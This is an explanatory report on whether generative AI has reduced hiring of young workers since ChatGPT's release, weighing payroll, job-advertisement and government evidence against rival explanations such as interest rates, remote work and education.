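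Some of their occupations later grew, and others, such as spinning and mining, shrank. Comparing trainees in growing and shrinking occupations directly would be unfair, because well-informed trainees would have avoided occupations that everyone expected to decline. In 1975, the research institute of the German employment agency published forecasts of demand for each occupation. Subtracting the forecast growth from the actual growth gives the part that trainees could not easily have planned for. People whose occupation did worse than forecast by 41 percentage points (one standard deviation) spent about 116 more days unemployed over the 25 years. The gap between the unluckiest and luckiest tenths of occupations was about a year and a half.

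The effect held even among the trainees who changed occupation at least once, about 77 percent of the total. Schmillen and Umkehrer found in *The scars of youth* that in Germany, each extra day of unemployment in the first eight years of a career led to about half a day more in the next sixteen.

The 116-day figure is fragile, though. A simple comparison between trainees gives only about 30 days. The larger figure comes from a method that uses differences in the mix of occupations between counties and industries. This method should correct for errors in measuring what trainees expected, but it is less precise. The choice of forecast matters even more, because the relationship is not statistically significant when each occupation's growth over the previous five years replaces the official forecast. The effect was also clear only for people who began training at 18 or later and for those in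 service occupations. The estimates cover unemployment, not pay, and the occupations declined for many reasons besides automation.

The German trainees also differ from newcomers to an automated occupation because they got in before the decline. They resemble the youngest telephone operators more than the girls who left school after the switch to dial. Their history is some evidence that choosing the wrong occupation at eighteen can cause harm for decades, even in a country with a strong economy. About 40 percent of Germans leave the occupation they trained for, according to Microeconomic Insights' *When Training and Work Don't Match*, so the harm probably comes more from what they lose by moving than from an inability to move.

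### Is an automated occupation like a recession?

In a recession, customers spend less and nearly every employer cuts hiring, including the good employers that graduates would otherwise have joined. When a machine replaces one occupation, other employers may be hiring as before, so a newcomer can go straight to a comparable job, as some would-be telephone operators seem to have done by becoming secretaries. The initial loss for would-be operators or typists was therefore probably smaller than the 9 to 11 percent in the recession studies, except for newcomers who had few other good options.

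The recovery could be slower, however. The unlucky Canadians caught up because better firms began hiring again while these workers were still young enough to move. If the better jobs have disappeared permanently, young workers may have nothing to move up to. If the 9 percent loss in the worked example never faded, it would add up to 90 percent of a year's pay after ten years instead of 45 percent, and it would still be growing.

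The effects of a general technology such as AI could resemble those of a recession or those of a single automation such as the dial telephone. For young people heading for office work, they would be closer to those of a recession if AI reduced junior hiring in most of the occupations open to them within the same few years. A graduate who couldn't get a programming job would then find fewer openings in accounting and marketing too. But AI could instead reach occupations at very different speeds, which would leave time to train for something else. It could also make services cheaper and so raise spending on other things, unlike a recession. In that case, AI would be more like a series of separate automations, each closer to the dial telephone. If junior hiring does fall in most of these occupations at once, the recession studies may understate the loss, because recessions end and the fall in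 hiring caused by AI might not.

Settling this would take records of individual newcomers for at least ten years. Researchers would need to know what each person, including those who were turned down, had trained for or applied to do, and then their pay, hours, occupation and employer in every later year. They would also need the date each employer automated the work, to compare people with the same training who came just before and just after it. To measure learning, they would have to test skills at the start and the end. Governments already hold much of this information, as the Canadian match of university, tax and payroll files shows, but not the dates of automation. People who left university in 2023, soon after generative AI began to spread through offices, will not have a ten-year record until 2033.

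## The case that AI is reducing junior hiring

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI widely known, in November 2022. It is too early to measure its effect on whole careers, but payroll files, online résumés and government records now show whom American employers hired in the first few years after the release. According to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

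Economists who suspect that AI is reducing junior hiring point out that, since late 2022, the number of young workers has fallen in occupations where AI can do much of the work, while the number of older workers in those occupations has held up. This evidence is more specific than a rise in graduate unemployment, which can have many causes.

### How economists measure AI exposure

The most common measure starts from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For a study published in 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. A task counts fully if the language model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software built around it. An occupation's score is roughly

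$$\beta = \frac{\text{tasks the model speeds up alone} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{tasks that need extra software})}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for eight of them, would need extra software to do so for six, and would be little help with the other six. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the score is $(8+3)/20 = 0.55$. The score estimates what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. The ratings date from 2023, when language models were much weaker, so they may understate the exposure of some occupations today.

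A second measure records what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index, from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. It also separates conversations in which the user hands over a whole task from those in which the user works with the AI, for example to learn something, improve a draft or check a result. Economists call the first automation and the second augmentation. The index covers only one company's users, and users of other chatbots may use AI differently.

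Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In the payroll data behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the best-known study every month, the most exposed fifth of occupations had 38 percent of the workers in November 2022 and the least exposed fifth had 6 percent. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and bank tellers rank fairly high. Stock clerks and home health aides rank low.

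### The gap among young workers

The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as it did elsewhere, it would now be 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent:

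$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.81.$$

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in other occupations. Only 11 points of that gap come from a fall in the number of young workers in exposed jobs, and the rest comes from growth in other occupations. Nobody can observe whether employment in the exposed jobs would otherwise have grown at that rate.

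The same calculation gave a gap of 15 percent with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened. News reports often give 13 or 16 percent, which come from earlier versions of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated those figures with a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19 percent.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups. There is also no sign of widespread job loss, since total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so a large fall among them barely changes the total.

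The Stanford lab updated its dashboard on October 21, 2026, and reports that the declines among young workers in exposed occupations have deepened. The figures by sex are more mixed:

| Workers aged 22–25 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, yearly change since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | −5.8 |
| Women, latest year | −5.4% | −3.6% | −1.8 |
| Men, yearly change since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | −5.2 |
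| Men, latest year | −3.1% | +1.1% | −4.2 |

Employment in the most exposed jobs shrank faster in the latest year than it did on average over the whole period. But employment also weakened in the least exposed jobs, especially for women, so the difference between the two groups grew more slowly than before. Some of the recent decline therefore looks like a general shortage of openings for young people. However, the least exposed fifth is small, so one year's figures for it may be unreliable.

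The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some divergence between the occupations predates ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

### Hiring and departures

Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed for all age groups, in exposed and less exposed occupations alike. Among young workers, hiring slowed more in the exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the employment gap mainly to this difference. Departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been pushing young people out of exposed jobs, departures should have risen there or at least slowed less.

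An age group can shrink quickly this way. Everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 was at least 25 by June 2026, and most were too old for the group. An employer that hires few people in their early twenties will soon have few workers that age, even if every existing employee stays.

The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* also reports that young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do after graduating. Layoffs and longer job searches among the unemployed contributed less.

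Most of the studies find that reduced hiring lowered young people's employment more than departures did, but the evidence isn't unanimous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. They caution that hiring and departures can affect each other, since a firm whose staff stay longer has fewer jobs to fill.

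### Where AI replaces work and where it assists

If AI is responsible, young workers' employment should fall most where people hand whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic index. The table's first column compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using the rated tasks. The other two show the change in employment for each additional standard deviation of automating or assisting use, with overall use of Claude held constant.

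| Age | Most against least exposed fifth | More automating use | More assisting use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

*Difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points.*

Using Claude to automate tasks is associated with lower employment among young workers. The relationship weakens steadily with age and is statistically significant only up to age 30. Using Claude to assist workers has no clear relationship with young people's employment and a small positive one with employment among workers over 40. The pattern is much the same in Anthropic's later data, from September 2025 to April 2026. Other explanations, such as higher interest rates, don't obviously account for young people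 faring worst in the occupations where Claude's users delegate the most.

Comparing states is a weaker version of the same test, because states where people use Claude heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most Claude use per worker. It fell least in the states with the least use.

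Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the age pattern with the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Language models learn from text, so they can do much of what new graduates learned from textbooks. An experienced worker knows when the manual is wrong and how to calm an angry client, and AI may make that knowledge more valuable by taking over the routine part of the job.

To check this, they scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score uses the formal education a job requires and knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score uses required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching others. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. After accounting for the share of workers with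 degrees, the result for experienced workers remains, but the result for young workers is no longer significant. The scores also describe occupations, not individuals, so they can't show that a 23-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same job differ in the way the theory requires.

Pay has changed little. Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed jobs. Young people who are hired seem to earn about as much as they would have before, so the losses seem to fall on those who aren't hired. Employers may be slow to change salaries, so pay could still fall later.

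### Firms that brought in AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms rather than occupations, because comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that cut junior jobs are the ones that use AI. The latest version, from May 2026, combines LinkedIn résumés going back to 2015 with about 199 million job advertisements from 281,000 American firms.

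Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had posted at least one advertisement for someone to build the technology into the firm's own work. A keyword search found 603,152 advertisements that mentioned generative AI, and a language model read these and picked out 131,845 that fit, posted by 10,433 firms. These firms are under 4 percent of the total but employ about 16 percent of the workers. As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how workers described their own jobs on LinkedIn. Mentions of generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at the adopters between early 2021 and late 2024, and by about 0.7 points elsewhere.

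From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It began to fall at the adopters in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affected the whole firm, also gives a fall of about 9 percent. The fall was mainly in occupations exposed to AI. It was largest among juniors from middle-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

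Reduced hiring also explains most of this decline. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. The average adopter hires about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so junior hiring fell by about 25 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the fall at about 80 percent because they compare it with the average across all firms, 5.06 junior hires a quarter, and most of those firms are far smaller than the adopters. The 25 percent figure also fits the fall in employment better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 after six quarters, or about 8 percent of the roughly 226 juniors at a typical adopter.

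These findings seem to conflict with experiments in which AI helps beginners most. In one with customer support agents, AI assistance raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, and by more among novices. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the two with a model of a firm whose juniors do the simpler tasks and seniors the harder ones. AI takes over the simplest tasks entirely, which is displacement, and makes people faster at the tasks that remain. For a task that juniors still do, the labor needed changes by the factor

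$$\frac{l_{\text{after}}}{l_{\text{before}}} = \rho\,(1+\delta)^{\sigma-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the gain in juniors' productivity, $\sigma$ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another, and $\rho$, which is at most one, reflects the firm's lower costs. If the firm needs a fixed amount of each task, $\sigma$ is close to zero and $\rho$ close to one. A 25 percent gain in productivity then means that 80 juniors can do what 100 did before. Faster juniors may also take over some of the seniors' work, which is the only force in the model that raises demand for them. The model holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out the extra sales that kept banks hiring tellers for so long.

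They tested two parts of the model on 355,013 advertisements from a sample of 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI could do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for juniors than in other firms', though the difference is only marginally significant. There was no such change in advertisements for seniors. The tests found no evidence that seniors' tasks were moving into junior jobs.

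The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at the adopters began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most of them had advertised any of the jobs used to classify them as adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped recruiting for work they expected AI to take over soon, since hiring fewer people now is cheaper than dismissing staff later. If so, and if managers expected too much of AI, some of the lost hiring could return.

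Hosseini and Lichtinger also lined up the adopters by the date of each firm's first job advertisement. Junior employment was steady for the eight quarters before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. One would expect this pattern if AI itself replaced the work. If managers had instead cut hiring in anticipation, firms that first advertised in 2024 should already have been losing juniors in 2023, and the comparison doesn't show that. The two results are hard to reconcile, perhaps because a job advertisement is a poor guide to when a firm began using AI.

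### Government records and evidence from abroad

ADP's clients and LinkedIn's users are not a random sample of American firms and workers. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) instead used government records that match employers with their employees. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state. This is less precise than comparing occupations, because exposed industries also employ people whose work AI can't do.

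After statistical adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was a drop in hiring, which began immediately. Greater exposure is associated with lower hiring of young people in most sectors, so technology firms alone don't account for the pattern. Tucker also finds signs that trends had already changed around the start of the pandemic.

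By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed industries had largely recovered, but this was because employment had shrunk. If an industry has 100 young workers and hires 20 a quarter, its hiring rate is 20 percent. If hiring drops and the workforce shrinks to 88, hiring 17.6 people a quarter brings the rate back to 20 percent, although 12 percent fewer young people are getting jobs. The rate can therefore recover despite a lasting loss of openings.

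Evidence from other countries is thinner. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) compared workers within the same employers in Sweden and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release, while employment of people over 50 has risen slightly. They also cite a British study that links AI to lower junior employment. In Denmark, a study that matched surveys of workers' AI use to their employment records found no effect on earnings or hours, even though Danes had taken up the tools quickly. That study covered people in work, so it could miss a fall in hiring.

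### Where the missing juniors went

Employers cut routine jobs, German factory work and American teller jobs largely by hiring fewer people, and the evidence so far suggests that AI is reducing jobs mostly in the same way. The switch to dial telephones also hurt women who were already operators, but the number of experienced workers in AI-exposed occupations has held up so far.

No one yet knows what happened to the young people whom employers would otherwise have hired. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, and 43 were in the others. By June 2026, for every 100 young workers in the original total, about 51 were in the most exposed groups and about 47 were in the others. Growth in less exposed jobs therefore made up for at most four of the six jobs lost. But the two counts cover almost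 entirely different people, so they can't show whether would-be programmers became home health aides instead. Some may have joined small firms that don't use ADP, and others may have stayed at university or still be looking for work.

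## The case that something else explains the fall in junior hiring

Most skeptics accept that employers have hired fewer young people in AI-exposed occupations since 2022, leaving employment there about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. They dispute the cause. The most exposed occupations are largely office jobs, which were also affected by the move to remote work in 2020, heavy hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and the steep rise in interest rates in 2022. Some skeptics also doubt that the fall is nearly as large outside the payroll data.

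Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these rival causes in their August 2026 paper. They calculated the gap in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, then recalculated it after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
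|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the work from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

In these data, controlling for interest rates and remote work changes the gap little, but controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves it. With all three controls, the gap is no longer statistically significant, and its margin of error, about −19 to +3 points, includes both no effect and the whole original gap. Some of the controls are also crude measures of the rival causes, so they may not fully account for them.

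### A decline that began before ChatGPT

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper by two economists at Google, analyzes 238 million American job advertisements. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of the year, although ChatGPT was not released until November. The economists argue that young people's employment began to fall late in 2022 because employers had stopped replacing departing workers months earlier.

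They also doubt that employers could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Nearly half the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March 2023, and it did not sell a version with the security guarantees that large firms want until that August.

Unemployment insurance records show similar timing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, estimated workers' monthly risk of claiming unemployment benefits in 22 broad occupational groups from 2015 to October 2025. The risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed occupations. This gap began to shrink early in 2022 and had disappeared in some later quarters, but the risk in exposed occupations leveled off after ChatGPT's release instead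 of rising faster.

Benefit claims are a poor measure of what happens to newcomers, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

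Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged early. In their payroll data, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as office work held up better in the pandemic. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

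Junior hiring kept falling for more than three years, but if employers were only correcting for pandemic overhiring, it should have stopped falling near its old level. Software is the most obvious place to look for a correction, because job advertisements for developers peaked early in 2022. That year, an American tax rule also began requiring firms to deduct developers' salaries over five years instead of all at once. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate barely changes when computer occupations are left out, and it is only slightly smaller without technology firms.

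In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations inside the same firms and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. They now attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. The later date also weakens the objection that the decline came too soon for AI to have caused it, since by 2024 firms had had a year or more to work out what the tools could do.

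Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped recruiting in anticipation of AI, but an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite counts against this. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to expect more automation of office work but did not change their hiring plans.

The skeptics are therefore right about 2022 and probably about much of 2023, but a post-pandemic correction is a much less convincing explanation for the losses since then.

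### Interest rates

Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in spring 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which they regard as the industries most sensitive to the cost of capital. The share in the least exposed fifth is under 2 percent. Advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than others early in 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

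Frank and colleagues tested this with their data on benefit claims. They let the link between AI exposure and unemployment risk vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, then checked whether the period after ChatGPT's release had any further effect. That effect was not significant, and adding it explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation. When they left out the interest rate, the effect of the ChatGPT period was large and highly significant.

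This test can't cleanly separate the two causes, because the whole country faced the same interest rate and the same ChatGPT release date, and rates began rising only eight months before the release. Rates were high for most of the period after the release, so both explanations predict much the same pattern. Unemployment claims also measure job loss, whereas the payroll studies attribute the fall mainly to reduced hiring.

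Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this differently, using other economists' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Those estimates are high for construction and similar work, which has little AI exposure, and low on average for exposed occupations. Controlling for them narrowed the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But the estimates come from rate changes before 2020, mainly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't distinguish young workers from old. They may well miss how the 2022 increases affected banks and software firms.

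The later timing is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Rates stabilized and then declined, while the gap among young workers went on widening.

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, which makes it somewhat easier to separate the effects of the two. A ProMarket analysis of every vacancy on the Swedish public employment service's website found little evidence for the ChatGPT explanation. However, the Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues found a relative fall among the youngest workers in exposed occupations. The two findings are compatible, because total vacancies can follow interest rates while employers also shift the remaining jobs towards experienced people.

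Higher interest rates probably helped start the hiring slowdown. They don't easily explain why young people in exposed occupations were still losing ground in 2026, unless the effect of higher borrowing costs lasts much longer than the rate increases.

### Remote work

The occupations that switched to remote work in 2020 are largely the ones that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranks occupations by their exposure to remote work and by their exposure to AI, and finds a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

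Remote work could reduce junior hiring even if AI did not exist. A new recruit is often worth less than their wage at first, and the employer hires them for what they will become. Lambert and Schindler put this into a model that gives the value of a junior to the firm as, in slightly simplified notation,

$$V_J = \frac{y - c - w + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}.$$

Here $y$ is what the junior produces in a year, $c$ is the value of the senior time spent supervising, and $w$ is the wage. Juniors become seniors at rate $\lambda$ and leave at rate $\delta$. The value of a senior is $V_S$, and the discount rate is $r$.

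Remote work could reduce junior hiring by making juniors harder to supervise and slower to promote. In a hypothetical firm, a junior produces $50,000 a year, uses $15,000 of senior time and earns $40,000, so the firm loses $5,000 a year. If a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, a fifth of juniors become seniors each year, a quarter leave and the discount rate is 5 percent, the junior is still worth $30,000. If remote work raises the cost of supervision to $17,000 and cuts the promotion rate to 15 percent, the junior's value falls to about $18,000, and the firm will hire fewer juniors. Other researchers have found effects in this direction. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18 percent more feedback, and young engineers gained most.

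Lambert and Schindler compared AI and remote work as explanations, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analyzed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either went with a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until it was indistinguishable from zero.

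They also checked which firms offered remote work, not just which occupations allowed it. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023 to 2025 than similar firms that hadn't.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap in the payroll data shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. AI exposure also still predicted a fall in the young share of new hires when they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. The two teams may disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and classified jobs by seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and classified workers by age. This means a 30-year-old in a junior post counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's data.

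A few occupations, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, have high AI exposure but generally have to be done on site, which helps separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Among young workers in jobs that people can't do from home, employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work therefore can't be the whole explanation, although nobody has shown convincingly how much of the fall it explains.

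Remote work and AI may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that moving office work online split junior jobs into separate tasks and put the routine ones into a form that computers can read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work did make automation easier, some of what Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work may be an early stage of automation.

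### Education, as a rival cause or a route for AI

Controlling for the share of workers with degrees changes the payroll estimates the most. One interpretation is that something other than AI made young graduates less attractive to employers. For instance, students may have learned less when schools and universities taught remotely during the pandemic.

Another interpretation is that AI reduced junior hiring in jobs that require a degree and left other jobs unaffected. Suppose AI drafts the memos that new graduates used to write, and employers hire 20 percent fewer young people in every graduate occupation and as many as before in the others. An economist who compares graduate occupations only with each other will find no difference and may conclude that AI had no effect, although it caused the whole fall. But the same pattern would appear if employers had lost interest in graduates for some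 other reason.

Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data contain no unexposed graduate occupation to compare with the exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control, about −9 and −18 points, as the ends of a range. In a slightly different group of firms, observed from 2021, the estimate with the control is −6 points and not statistically significant.

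They also divided occupations by education. Where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and the most exposed occupations did little worse than the rest. This favors the skeptics, though nearly all such occupations have at least moderate exposure, so a large difference would be hard to find. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment of workers up to age 30 grew in the least exposed occupations and shrank in the most exposed, which remote university teaching can't easily explain.

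Frank and colleagues used three million course syllabi to estimate how much each graduate's education overlapped with tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found jobs slightly faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations were paid somewhat more. They should have done worse if AI had made their learning worthless. However, the differences are modest, students choose their own courses, and the newest syllabi date from 2017.

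Their finding on pay fits the skeptics' case less well. First jobs in more exposed occupations used to pay more, but about 70 percent of that premium disappeared after ChatGPT's release. This result is uncertain because the salaries are estimates from a commercial model, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between exposure and starting pay in actual payroll records.

Education is the skeptics' best argument that the effect is smaller than estimated. Accounting for it could cut the estimate by half or more, but these data can't show whether that adjustment is justified.

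### A payroll sample that may not represent the country

The firms in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample are larger than average, and their staff work in more AI-exposed occupations than the workforce as a whole. The main sample includes only firms that stayed with the payroll company throughout, so it leaves out those that closed. Employment at these firms grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1 percent nationwide outside farming.

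Job titles are also missing for about 30 percent of workers, and the researchers filled many of the gaps from the same person's earlier or later records. With those gaps filled, the number of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 12 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. Without this step, it fell 8 percent.

They compared their results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. The table shows the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024.

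| Industry | Payroll sample | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

*In percentage points.*

The survey's national estimate is about a sixth of the payroll figure, which lies outside the estimate's margin of error. Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it accounts for immigration in 2024. But a simple count of respondents gives a gap of −4.7 points, which is still far smaller than the payroll figure.

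The survey and payroll data agree closely in professional, information and financial services, so young people probably did lose ground in exposed jobs there. The 19 percent figure is a poor guide to the whole country, though the survey comparison ends in 2024 and the payroll gap has widened since.

### A market with little hiring of any kind

Economists call a job market "low hire, low fire" when employers rarely dismiss people and rarely recruit, which makes a first job hard to find even though it suits people who already have work. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn figures from July 2025 that show entry-level hiring 23 percent below its pre-pandemic level and all hiring 18 percent below. On those figures, most of the fall in entry-level hiring came from a general slowdown.

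A general hiring slowdown can also look like one specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers stop all hiring for a year but dismiss nobody. Employment at ages 22 to 25 falls by a quarter as the 25-year-olds turn 26, while the older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Iscenko and Curto Millet use this example to argue that the age pattern in the payroll data is partly an illusion.

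They add that job ads for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and the junior ones stabilized sooner. Frank and colleagues report that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same parallel decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that jobs requiring a degree recruit more people at 22 or later, but that the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations also appears in jobs that don't require one and among 18- to 21-year-olds. Exposed and unexposed occupations normally recruit at more similar rates in those groups. A general freeze would have to be deeper in exposed occupations to produce the gap, and the reason for that would still need explaining. The freeze argument does weaken the evidence for AI from older workers' steady employment, because a freeze on hiring at every age would also leave their employment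 steady.

Young people may also be choosing other fields. A comment on *Looking for evidence of AI impacts in the age structure of occupations*, an online analysis that found no general fall in the young share of exposed occupations up to 2024, suggests that some young people may avoid fields such as translation because they expect AI to reduce demand. If this were the main cause, employers should be struggling to recruit and starting pay should be rising, but the payroll data show no such rise in pay.

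Graduate unemployment is a less precise measure of the whole market. In January 2026, Iscenko and Curto Millet quoted Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing unemployment of 4.8 percent among recent graduates aged 22 to 27, 7.4 percent among all young workers of that age, and 4 percent among workers overall. SIEPR's higher figure of 5.6 percent may cover different ages.

Unemployment figures miss graduates who settle for jobs that don't require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that their share has risen slightly over three years but is below its level in 2017 and after the Great Recession. It does not consider AI exposure the cause of the weak market. These rates combine graduates in exposed and unexposed fields, so they could hide a large loss in a few occupations.

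### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is replacing juniors, the firms that use it should be losing them fastest. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the same study that found no effect on the earnings or hours of people using AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven exposed occupations from software development to teaching, and their employment records ran to December 2024.

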